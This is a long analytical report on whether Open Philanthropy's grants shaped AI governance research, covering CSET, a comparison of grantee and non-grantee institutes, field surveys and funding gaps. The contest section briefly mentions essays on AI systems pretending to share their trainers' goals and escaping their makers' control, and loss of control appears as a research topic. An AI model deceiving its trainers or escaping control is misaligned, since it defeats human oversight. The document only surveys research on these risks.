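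Chip controls could serve either aim. They could keep the United States ahead, limit how many countries can build the most dangerous systems, or give governments a way to enforce an agreement. They might also make China feel threatened and speed up a race, which was one of Open Philanthropy's fears in 2019. CSET mostly presents its chip work in terms of access, supply and competition, so there is little sign that the funder's worry about accidents determined the researchers' approach.

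Some of CSET's research on China does tend to ease the rivalry. In 2024, Sam Bresnick found large technical obstacles to China's military AI, and he wrote in the magazine Lawfare about Chinese scholars' fear that AI could escalate a conflict. CSET also studied automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too readily) and how governments can make credible promises about their plans for AI. An official who read these papers would learn about the dangers that Open Philanthropy thought its rivals in the national security debate neglected.

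But the competitive language had become very prominent by 2025. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, testimony on how to "protect U.S. advantages over China in frontier AI", and a warning that China's varied approach could threaten American leadership. In the report, CSET also promises research on how good governance can strengthen "democratic competitiveness in AI". This is very close to Berger and Oehlsen's 2025 statement that democracies should keep their competitive advantage.

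The order of events makes it unlikely that CSET took this view from its funder. CSET's workforce agenda aimed to keep an American advantage four years before Berger and Oehlsen wrote, when Open Philanthropy was still on record as wary of such thinking. Either the funder learned from grantees like CSET, or both responded to China's progress and the race that followed ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy also changed the field in a way it had not quite intended, because its money greatly expanded research on technological competition, much of it framed in the terms it had hoped to soften.

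CSET disagreed with others in Open Philanthropy's circle about computing power. Several grantees, such as IAPS, work on compute governance. CSET's *AI and Compute* argued that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing, and its survey of more than 400 AI researchers found that talent was the main resource. In his letter for 2023, Murdick wrote that discussion of compute and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink". A CSET researcher warned in DefenseScoop the next year that focusing on the largest models could lock America into an expensive way of developing AI. An institute that mainly wanted to please this funder would have had little reason to publish these doubts. They are also somewhat at odds with CSET's own early work, in which it had told officials how much chips mattered.

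CSET's position on regulation moved in the same direction as its funder's. In July 2024, CSET argued that the government should rely on existing legal powers to make AI safe, at least in the near term, which fits Open Philanthropy's old fear of acting too early. In 2025, three CSET researchers wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by banning state AI laws. Berger and Oehlsen's more favourable view of regulation dates from the same year. Many people outside Open Philanthropy's circle also came to want more regulation after ChatGPT, so the similarity is weak evidence that the funder influenced CSET.

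### How CSET says it chooses topics

CSET says its research agenda is based on questions from policymakers and other leaders and on its own staff's judgement about where more analysis would help. It does not list donors as a source. Its culture statement describes its approach as independent of "government, funder or ideological perspectives". CSET asks donors to respect its intellectual independence. It also requires employees to disclose outside interests and can remove them from projects where those interests create a conflict. These rules for employees do not limit how much of CSET's income may come from one donor.

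The record supports the first half of CSET's account quite well. American officials have asked about China from the beginning. Toner testified about China's pursuit of AI before a congressional commission in June 2019, five months after the first grant. In 2023, CSET counted more than 600 engagements with decision-makers, including over 300 briefings and eight testimonies. Officials' demand explains the large share of work on China, chips and the military better than Open Philanthropy's stated views do, since research that followed those views would include more work on accidents and catastrophic misuse.

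It does raise a different problem of independence. If officials are preoccupied with superiority, as Open Philanthropy believed, a think tank that lets their questions guide its research will tend to study superiority. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to correct officials' priorities, but CSET has to answer officials' questions to serve them well.

Staff had a good deal of freedom as well. Murdick said in 2021 that the long grants let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables, and that experts shaped the agenda. But Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy's trust in CSET to pursue the mission written into the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to winning more money. So the funder agreed on a broad mission with CSET in advance and let staff choose projects within it. That mission, security and emerging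 technology, is broad enough to include papers on both AI accidents and Chinese talent programmes, but it would hardly cover a study of, say, AI and the welfare system.

Other funders wanted some of the same work. Hewlett's first grant, in 2019, was for an introduction to accident risk in cyber operations. Its second, in 2022, covered how AI can fail in cybersecurity and how rivals' pursuit of AI could endanger strategic stability. These topics closely resemble the accidents and emergent effects that Open Philanthropy had described. Someone who saw only Open Philanthropy's name on CSET's list of donors could easily credit it alone with an interest that Hewlett shared.

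### After the last Open Philanthropy grant

A change in funding should show whether money had kept CSET's research focused on its funder's concerns. Murdick wrote in CSET's 2023 report that the center would diversify its funding in 2024. CSET's report for 2025 lists 13 donors who gave that year, and Open Philanthropy is not among them. The largest donors were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. The smallest donors included Nvidia and Richard Danzig, whose report on technological superiority Open Philanthropy had cited in 2019.

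CSET is doing more research on the dangers of advanced AI since Open Philanthropy's grants stopped, which suggests that it did not study them mainly to keep the funder's support. Toner became interim director on September 2, 2025, and permanent director in June 2026. Her strategic review set four priorities: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, a project called ATLAS to draw insights from scientific data, and the security and governance of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). For 2025, Murdick had emphasised military and cyber uses of AI, the security of AI systems, and the workforce.

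CSET has also advertised for a leader of a new team on frontier AI. The advertisement, *Frontier AI Research Lead*, lists subjects to study, including the prospects for artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence", increasingly capable AI agents, and Chinese frontier research. Candidates could qualify partly by knowing the debates about dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which are two of Open Philanthropy's worst cases. In January 2026, CSET published a report on how companies use AI to speed up their own AI research.

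This is some evidence that CSET's interest in its subjects did not depend on Open Philanthropy's money, but it is weaker than it looks because that money had probably not run out. In August 2021, CSET expected its funds to last from 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy's grants average $14.6 million a year over those seven years, while the gifts CSET reported for 2025 could have totaled as little as $2.4 million. At GovAI's 2025 cost per employee, the 63 people CSET employed in 2023 would cost nearly $19 million a year. Unless Falls and Google.org gave many times the $1 million minimum, CSET was still relying largely on earlier grants when it developed its new priorities.

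Toner's own views are another explanation. CSET (2025) credits her with a large part in its strategy and research since 2019, and she has written about AI safety for most of that time. She also served on OpenAI's board, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) notes. A director with her interests would probably have expanded this research whoever funded it. Open Philanthropy still deserves some credit, since it employed her before CSET existed and then funded the institute she came to run, but the effect of selecting her would have come after a very long delay.

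Her promotion cannot fully explain the expansion, because some of it happened earlier. CSET held a workshop on AI agents in 2024 and its workshop on automating AI research in the summer of 2025, when Murdick was still director. By then AI agents had become much more capable, and officials, companies and journalists were asking about them. A think tank that follows policymakers' questions would have moved towards frontier AI for that reason alone.

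CSET might also have hoped for another grant from Coefficient Giving, which was rapidly increasing its spending on AI in 2026. A new team on loss of control would fit that funder's interests better than another study of Chinese military contracts. But the same review put American and Chinese technology first among the priorities, and Toner promised to "double down" on it. CSET's 2026 publications include a new series on what the Chinese military wants to buy, and *Outpaced*, on why the American military takes so long to approve secure software. An institute trying to win back this funder would more likely have cut this work than expanded it.

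CSET's research in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, because the old grants will certainly be spent by then. If research on frontier AI continues with money from Google.org, Falls and other donors, CSET's staff probably value it for their own reasons. If it shrinks without a new grant from Coefficient Giving, or grows only after one, the funder's money will have mattered more than it appears to have so far.

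## Do grantees across the field share the funder's priorities?

Grantees share Open Philanthropy's choice of subject much more than its conclusions. The governance institutes it funds mostly study severe risks from advanced AI, while institutes with other funders mostly study harms that AI already causes. Much of this difference probably existed before the grants. Grantees often disagree with the funder and with one another about forecasts and policy. Nobody has measured how much of the agreement the funding caused, because the main studies of the field don't record who paid for the research.

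### Eight institutes compared

The table compares four institutes that Open Philanthropy has funded (GovAI, IAPS, LawAI and Epoch AI) with four that get most of their money from other sources. The Nuffield Foundation set up one of the second group, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, in 2018. The other three are American and have had grants from general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. AI Now studies the power of large technology companies, and Data & Society studies how automation affects people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after leaving Google.

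| The funder's proposition | GovAI, IAPS, LawAI, Epoch AI | Ada Lovelace, AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may come soon | Epoch AI measures the trends, and the others plan for much more capable systems | AI Now and DAIR criticise such forecasts, and the other two seldom make them |
| Worst cases matter most | Mostly yes, though GovAI also studies jobs | No: they study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and corporate power |
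| Regulation should be proportionate | Much work on rules for the largest developers; Epoch AI takes no position | They generally want rules for many more uses of AI |
| Safety should stay bipartisan | Seldom a research subject | Seldom a research subject |
| Democracies should keep their lead | IAPS's work on chip controls fits; little from Epoch AI or LawAI | AI Now criticises the race with China as an excuse for weak rules |

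The two groups of institutes differ most clearly over worst cases. All four funded institutes organise their work around advanced AI and its largest effects, and none of the other four does. If four of the eight institutes were picked at random, the probability of picking exactly the four with this focus would be 1 in 70, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in so small a sample.

The choice of institutes is a bigger weakness, because these eight are well known partly for representing one side or the other. Adding CSET, which has published many papers on China and the workforce, would make the funded group look less uniform. Adding a university centre that works on both kinds of harm would do the same for the other group. The table also reduces dozens of publications to a few words, and someone else might classify them differently.

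The two groups are closer on regulation than their reputations suggest. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute looked to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies may sell them, as an example for regulating large AI models. Such a system would go further than the state and federal bills that Berger and Oehlsen praised in 2025. Data & Society has studied red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unintended output, and several of Open Philanthropy's grantees also work on testing.

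The funded institutes' earlier records suggest that selection explains part of the gap. LawAI published a research agenda that covered AI in 2021, two years before its first known grant from Open Philanthropy. GovAI is harder to judge because there is no published agenda from before the funding to compare with the later one. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, was already working on the politics of AI when Open Philanthropy supported him at Yale in 2017, a year before he published his agenda for AI governance research.

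### What studies of the field have measured

Priorities can also spread through a community without any funder asking for them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that effective altruists, people concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and AI safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where members meet the same ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from someone with similar views, enter a contest, and later take those views to a company or a government.

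Ahmed and colleagues include funding in their account but didn't measure its effect. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund. She described the community as small then but "very well funded" by philanthropies and technology billionaires. A study that starts from a funder's list of grants will mostly find people the funder liked. The team also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so its work can't show whether AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and foundations, agree with one another just as much.

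Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared the AI safety and AI ethics research communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 44.6% had only safety keywords, 45.9% had only ethics keywords, and the rest were mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

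Some of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because their shared paper counts towards both. They compared the result with randomly shuffled labels, but that doesn't correct for this problem. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used keywords from both sides, so the division is less complete than the 83.1% suggests. The analysis has no funding data. Grants could have kept the two groups apart, but so could the different training of computer scientists and social scientists.

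In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed safety research in journals and at conferences and found much broader interests than the funder's. They searched two databases on November 1, 2023, for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and sorted the risks these papers addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the old problem of how to build an AI that lets people correct it.

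The review is good evidence that many people who work on AI safety don't start from the risk of extinction or other catastrophes, but it is weaker evidence about grantees. The search term "robust" brings in statistical work by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out web forums and most preprints, where many grantees publish first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded each paper's year, citations and authors' affiliations, but not its funders.

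Of these four studies, only the most recent asked researchers about funding. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why so few of them do research with human subjects. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6 on average) and lack of funding second (2.3). Governance researchers rated lack of funding higher than any other group did (2.6), but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Bo and colleagues didn't ask who funded each person, so they couldn't compare Coefficient Giving's grantees with other researchers.

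Their interviews suggest why a field might favour technical work even if no funder preferred it. One researcher lost a major grant and had to give up a $300,000 study of people using AI. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Researchers with little money or time will tend to choose the cheaper method whatever their funders believe. Speaking about a conference meant to bring the two communities together, one interviewee also said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

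Agreement can also last longer if researchers seldom check one another's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Nine discussed their own limitations at some length. Navaie was the only rater in this pilot study, and with only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%.

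### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is an AI company's promise to have certain protections in place if a future model gains a certain dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company would not release it until users had no easy way to get those instructions.

Researchers were the first to publish the idea of "responsible scaling policies", but Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, was working on something similar months earlier. In early 2023, the funder announced in its newsletter that he was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that could prevent AI companies from deploying dangerous systems. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, published its proposal for the policies that September, according to the Federation of American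 Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) thought "responsible scaling policies" was the first phrase anyone used for the concept.

A year after the ARC Evals proposal, Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, presented the framework as a way to prepare for risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, credited METR, Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government, among others, with pioneering the idea. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen included it in a list of work they found valuable, some of which Open Philanthropy had funded.

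The order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom here, because the inventors belonged to one small circle. Christiano founded the organisation where METR began. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, he, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had shared an outlook since about 2015. All three expected AI to improve gradually and thought its safety problems were easier to solve than many earlier writers on the subject did. People with that outlook would naturally like a plan that lets companies keep building until tests show a particular danger. Karnofsky probably helped shape the idea as a colleague of these researchers, not by publishing a position that grantees then copied.

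Money could more easily have influenced the idea's later spread. GovAI came to study companies' safety policies, and Coefficient Giving invited work on promises to stop at certain danger levels in its 2026 call for governance research. But by then several large companies had published such policies, so any governance researcher had a good reason to study them. People in the field still disagree about how much talent the idea drew away from efforts to slow AI down directly. Measuring the funder's influence would require knowing whether institutes without its money took up the subject more slowly.

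### Enforcement built into chips

The second idea is to build rules into the chips that train and run AI models. A chip might report its location, not run without a valid licence, or limit how many other chips it can work with. A government could then check whether anyone had smuggled chips abroad or used too many of them for a forbidden purpose.

Researchers published an early version of this idea before the funder did. In 2020, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of co-authors called for better security features on AI chips, mainly so that outsiders could check what developers said about their systems. Some of the co-authors worked at institutes that Open Philanthropy funded. The US export controls of October 2022 then gave officials a practical reason to want chips they could track.

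Muehlhauser publicly supported the idea in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's newsletter announced his list of 12 tentative policies for reducing existential risk from AI. One was to require security features on the most advanced chips. In January 2024, CNAS published a detailed study of the subject by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Coefficient Giving later named CNAS and RAND as think tanks it had supported to explore such mechanisms.

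The funder seems to have adopted an idea that was already circulating among researchers and then paid for more work on it. That is still influence, since engineers and lawyers may have spent months on chip security because a grant was available. But the export controls would have drawn some of the later attention to the idea anyway.

Muehlhauser's list also puts the funder's shift on regulation earlier. His ideas included licences for developing the most advanced models, so a senior member of staff was publicly open to strict rules two years before Berger and Oehlsen's essay, though still after the release of ChatGPT.

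### Grantees and prize winners who disagreed

The two conflicting papers on AI and biological attacks show that grantees can publish results that weaken the case for the funder's worries. RAND compared teams that planned attacks with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The other paper was more alarming, but as Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged, the two tested somewhat different conditions, so both could be correct. Open Philanthropy was still supporting RAND in 2025, which it would not have done if it wanted only alarming results.

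The essay contest is also good evidence of tolerance, but the funder later described one detail of it incorrectly. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the contest's top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. The list of winners in Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* shows that the institute's $75,000 award was separate from the contest. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) confirms this, since it records $225,000 for the six contest winners and doesn't mention the institute.

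The institute was also already a grantee when it won the prize. Its paper reported a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which ran from June to October 2022 without money from Open Philanthropy for that purpose. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The prize came in 2023, so the institute kept publishing inconvenient results once it had the funder's money.

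The actual contest winners were sceptical too. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and gave two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000:

- **Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000)** argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If people expected either great wealth or extinction soon, they would save less, and interest rates would be higher.
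- **Quintin Pope ($50,000)** argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to become much more capable all at once and escape their makers' control.
- **David Wheaton ($37,500)** put the chance that AI systems will by default only pretend to share their trainers' goals at under 1%.
- **Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500)** estimated the chance of a catastrophe from how often comparable events have happened.
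- **Michael Cohen ($25,000)** argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe for humanity.
- **Alex Bates ($25,000)** argued that forecasts of AI risk look different once they take proper account of uncertainty.

Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning essays, and that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The contest rewarded disagreement about how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. An essay arguing that discrimination deserves more attention than either question would have had little chance of winning because it wouldn't have answered the judges' questions. Ahmed and colleagues listed prize competitions among the ways the community maintains itself, and this contest could have helped do so even though its winners were sceptics.

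Open Philanthropy was also slower than others to expand its support for technical safety research. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making this research more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". It welcomed AISTOF's independent grants in the area. In this case researchers and other funders moved first, the opposite of what one would expect if they simply followed the largest funder.

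Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, seems to be another case of researchers moving before funders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 analysis of 323 events in the field, counted about 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but identified only about $1 million in grants. Governance funding, by contrast, grew ahead of publications, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. However, the grant data are very incomplete. They include $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI in 2025.

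Some people doubt that interest in interpretability arose independently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed its popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article also cites two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who explained it more mildly, joking that "Funders need grant recipients" and that there was free pizza. Anthropic's own research is probably the bigger influence, because an AI company can pay for interpretability work without a publicly listed grant. Transformer is itself a grantee, and the article discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but it still criticises the closeness of funders and researchers in AI safety.

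Grantees disagree about strategy as well. Campos and Schiff described disputes over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or increase it, and over whether to halt the development of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money from Open Philanthropy for years, yet its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a halt and rejected the gradual approach that Karnofsky favoured. Critics thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI had sped up AI progress. Campos and Schiff thought such disputes would persist because there is little evidence about which strategy prevents a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

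*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found more division among them than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, which probably brought out some disagreements they would usually keep to themselves. The instruction also suggests that deferring to respected colleagues is common enough in this field to distort an ordinary interview.

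### What other AI researchers believe

The best baseline for the funder's forecasts is a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that has received grants from Open Philanthropy. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, respondents put the 50% date at 2116, so the difference in wording moved the date by 69 years.

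The first of these forecasts is at least as bold as Open Philanthropy's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036. It is also close to the estimates of the funder's own contest judges, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. A grantee who expects transformative AI fairly soon therefore shares a common view among AI researchers in general.

Outside researchers also took the worst cases seriously, but they didn't rank them as far above other harms as the funder did. Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. The contest judges gave 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived by 2070, so the lowest judge's estimate was about the same as the survey median. In the survey, 86% of respondents said false information deserved substantial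 or extreme concern, 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful weapons such as engineered viruses, and 71% about worsening economic inequality. Open Philanthropy treated the weapons as a priority and inequality as a minor one.

The survey is now three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then. More recently, Bo and colleagues asked a much smaller group, about 71% of whom worked in universities, to rate four possible harms, including loss of skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Respondents in every discipline rated extinction and biased decisions as high risks, but thought lost skills and biased decisions were more immediate. Most respondents came from a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they probably think about extinction more than the average computer scientist does. Still, concern about extinction clearly extends beyond Coefficient Giving's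 grantees.

### How much agreement is left to explain?

Most of the agreement about timing can be explained without funding, since AI researchers in general give similar forecasts. The shift towards regulation came after ChatGPT's release and was also common among people with other funders. The wish to preserve a democratic lead appeared in CSET's work years before the funder stated it. Bipartisanship is a political tactic and hardly appears in research agendas, so it can't be tested this way.

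Selection could produce much of the strong focus on worst cases that remains. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, papers that clearly belonged to either safety or ethics were split almost evenly between the two. If new institutes were divided the same way, and the funder was five times as likely to support those concerned with catastrophe, about 83% of its grantees would have that focus without anyone changing their mind. The fivefold difference is the same as in the earlier example of the 100 research groups. There would be a 48% chance that all four funded institutes in a sample like the one above shared that focus.

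A clean split also requires all four of the other institutes to lack that focus. If the funder backed half of the institutes concerned with catastrophe and a tenth of the rest, 64% of those without a grant would lack it. The chance that all four would lack it is 17%, which lowers the chance of a clean split to about 8%. Selection alone would therefore seldom produce a clean split among eight randomly chosen institutes, but these eight were picked as well-known representatives of each side, which makes one more likely. Conference papers are also only a rough guide to what institutes would study.

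The funder probably has more influence on which solutions grantees study than on whether they believe AI is dangerous. If-then commitments and chip enforcement both fit its outlook, its staff helped to develop or promote them, and its money paid for some of the later work. Both are much less prominent in the work of AI Now and DAIR. However, new company policies and export controls explain some of the interest, so the excess agreement that selection and events don't explain is probably modest.

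## Which questions and groups get less support?

Open Philanthropy appears to give little money to conservative policy groups, campaigns to pause AI development, research on harms that AI already causes, and public advocacy that confronts AI companies. Its donors limited funding for conservative groups, and its staff's own rules exclude much of the research on existing harms. It is less clear who, if anyone, refused to fund the pause campaigns and confrontational advocacy. Jaan Tallinn funds some work of each kind, but he has much less to give. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts his grants for that year at $51 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI alone.

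### Did the staff refuse, or the donors?

Open Philanthropy's staff hold back recommendations that they expect the donors behind Good Ventures to dislike. Good Ventures funds nearly everything the staff do recommend, so a refusal usually looks like the staff's choice even when it reflects the donors' preferences. When Good Ventures withdrew from several small causes in 2024, Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for grants that could use up the donors' limited time and attention, according to *An update from Good Ventures*.

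Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally), but Good Ventures, the main donor, declined in 2024 and only agreed to consider it in October 2025. In between, a researcher might have received nothing from Good Ventures even with the staff's full support.

In the discussion below the 2024 announcement, Moskovitz explained that he had long deferred to the staff but found that grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money. He therefore cut the areas where he was least convinced of the value and expected the most trouble. He also wrote of Open Philanthropy, "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

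Moskovitz's most persistent critic is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the web forum LessWrong. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, the staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions, so after that a project had to be obviously safe for his reputation. The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided", and Moskovitz has called bad publicity too narrow an explanation. However, *Manifund 2025 Regrants* mentions "plenty of cases" in which Open Philanthropy saw an opportunity but could not fund it, for reasons such as reputational risk.

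Lightcone has received both kinds of refusal. By Habryka's account, about a year before the 2024 withdrawal, the staff turned down his request for money to develop Lightspeed Grants, a system for helping more donors give to AI safety. The donors' decision then ruled out any grants to Lightcone. Yet in 2026 Moskovitz provided $3.0 million of the $3.7 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for Lightcone. He may have changed his mind, or may be more willing to support such groups when someone else evaluates them. The second explanation would fit his complaint about having to answer for every grant.

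The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what SFF recommended for Lightcone and for the conservative and pause groups below. Tallinn's figures include matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors give too.

| Group | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,311 | 671 | 3,011 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 777 | 254 | 785 |
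| Institute for Family Studies | — | 295 | — |
| PauseAI Global | — | 1,017 | 480 |
| PauseAI Deutschland | — | 38 | — |

### Conservative policy groups

The evidence that Coefficient Giving turned groups away is strongest for conservative ones, because it said itself that some of them were a poor fit for Good Ventures. It also had a tactical reason to look for other donors, since conservative groups benefit from having visibly conservative funders. Moskovitz and Tuna have long been large donors to Democrats, so their money could make such a group less persuasive to Republicans.

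Some critics have said that Open Philanthropy would not fund any American policy work even slightly right of centre. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one reply pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had cited for building conservative support for foreign aid. Habryka answered that a Norwegian group was not relevant because he had meant American politics.

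Open Philanthropy's governance staff dispute the stronger claim. They say they regularly recommend conservative projects to other donors, and that good proposals are scarcer than money. They may be right about the shortage, but the donors could have helped cause it. Someone considering leaving a job to start a conservative AI institute would reasonably hesitate after hearing that the field's largest donor was not interested. The staff would then see few proposals and conclude that few people wanted to do the work.

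The limit loosened on October 1, 2025, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Its article calling some conservative groups a poor fit came out the next day, so the change was only partial. If the old limit was discouraging founders, the number of conservative proposals should have risen since then.

Other funding for this work is modest. SFF recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, in 2025 and $1.04 million in 2026. Three-quarters of the 2026 amount came from Moskovitz, so he evidently doesn't object to all right-leaning groups. Tallinn alone supported the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative institute best known for its work on marriage.

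Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. This gives a rough idea of how much Good Ventures' limits matter, but the estimate comes from an appeal for new donors and also covers groups that simply want a wider range of funders.

### Campaigns for a pause

Tallinn favours restricting AI much more openly than Open Philanthropy does. His published priorities for SFF include certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI computation, making developers liable for harm, giving committees a veto over dangerous projects, and building off-switches. Open Philanthropy's leaders have preferred proportionate rules.

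The two donors' grants differ less than these statements suggest. In 2026, SFF recommended $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and Moskovitz supplied about a third of it. PauseAI Global received 1.7% of Moskovitz's contribution to SFF's main round and 3.0% of Tallinn's.

SFF's evaluators picked the group, so the grant doesn't prove that Moskovitz supports a pause. But he may well have had a chance to stop the grant. In the previous year's round, Tallinn decided how much to rely on each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

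Tallinn had supported strict limits on AI before Moskovitz joined SFF. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder wants to halt AI development. Of that, $1.4 million depended on gifts from others. The fund also recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which uses opinion polls to argue for stronger rules, and $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement.

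None of this shows that Open Philanthropy turned pause campaigners away, because a grants database looks the same whether PauseAI was rejected or never applied. If PauseAI did apply, Open Philanthropy's staff could have declined for reasons unrelated to its aim. They mostly fund research and training rather than advocacy for particular measures, because they are unsure which measures would help.

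A small budget is another obstacle for campaigns. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders, though it would consider them if those funders had turned them down. Of the 88 grants SFF recommended in 2025, 38 were for less than $200,000. Coefficient Giving also generally preferred research projects based at established institutions, a preference that a volunteer campaign would struggle to meet.

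A researcher could still have applied for funding to study a pause. The call covered international agreements and limits on training larger models, and a study of how governments could enforce a pause would have fit both subjects. The staff's rules therefore excluded more of the campaigning for a pause than of the research on one.

### Research on present harms

The governance call excluded research on discrimination or working conditions unless it was relevant to catastrophe. The staff set this rule in advance, and there is no sign that the donors wanted to fund more of this work than the staff did. Most researchers in these fields presumably never applied, so the staff may have rejected very few of them.

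*Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the German research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety as evidence that fears of superintelligence affect where money goes. It describes the whole sum as funding for alignment research, but McAleese's overview gives the same figure as the total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Either way, the figure covers only what Open Philanthropy supported, and a researcher studying hiring algorithms might have found money elsewhere.

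SFF does invite some of this research. Its 2026 call, *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, set aside $2–4 million for a Fairness Track on subjects including monopoly, unfair discrimination, and the interests of people outside rich countries. A Freedom Track with the same budget covers free speech, privacy, and self-government.

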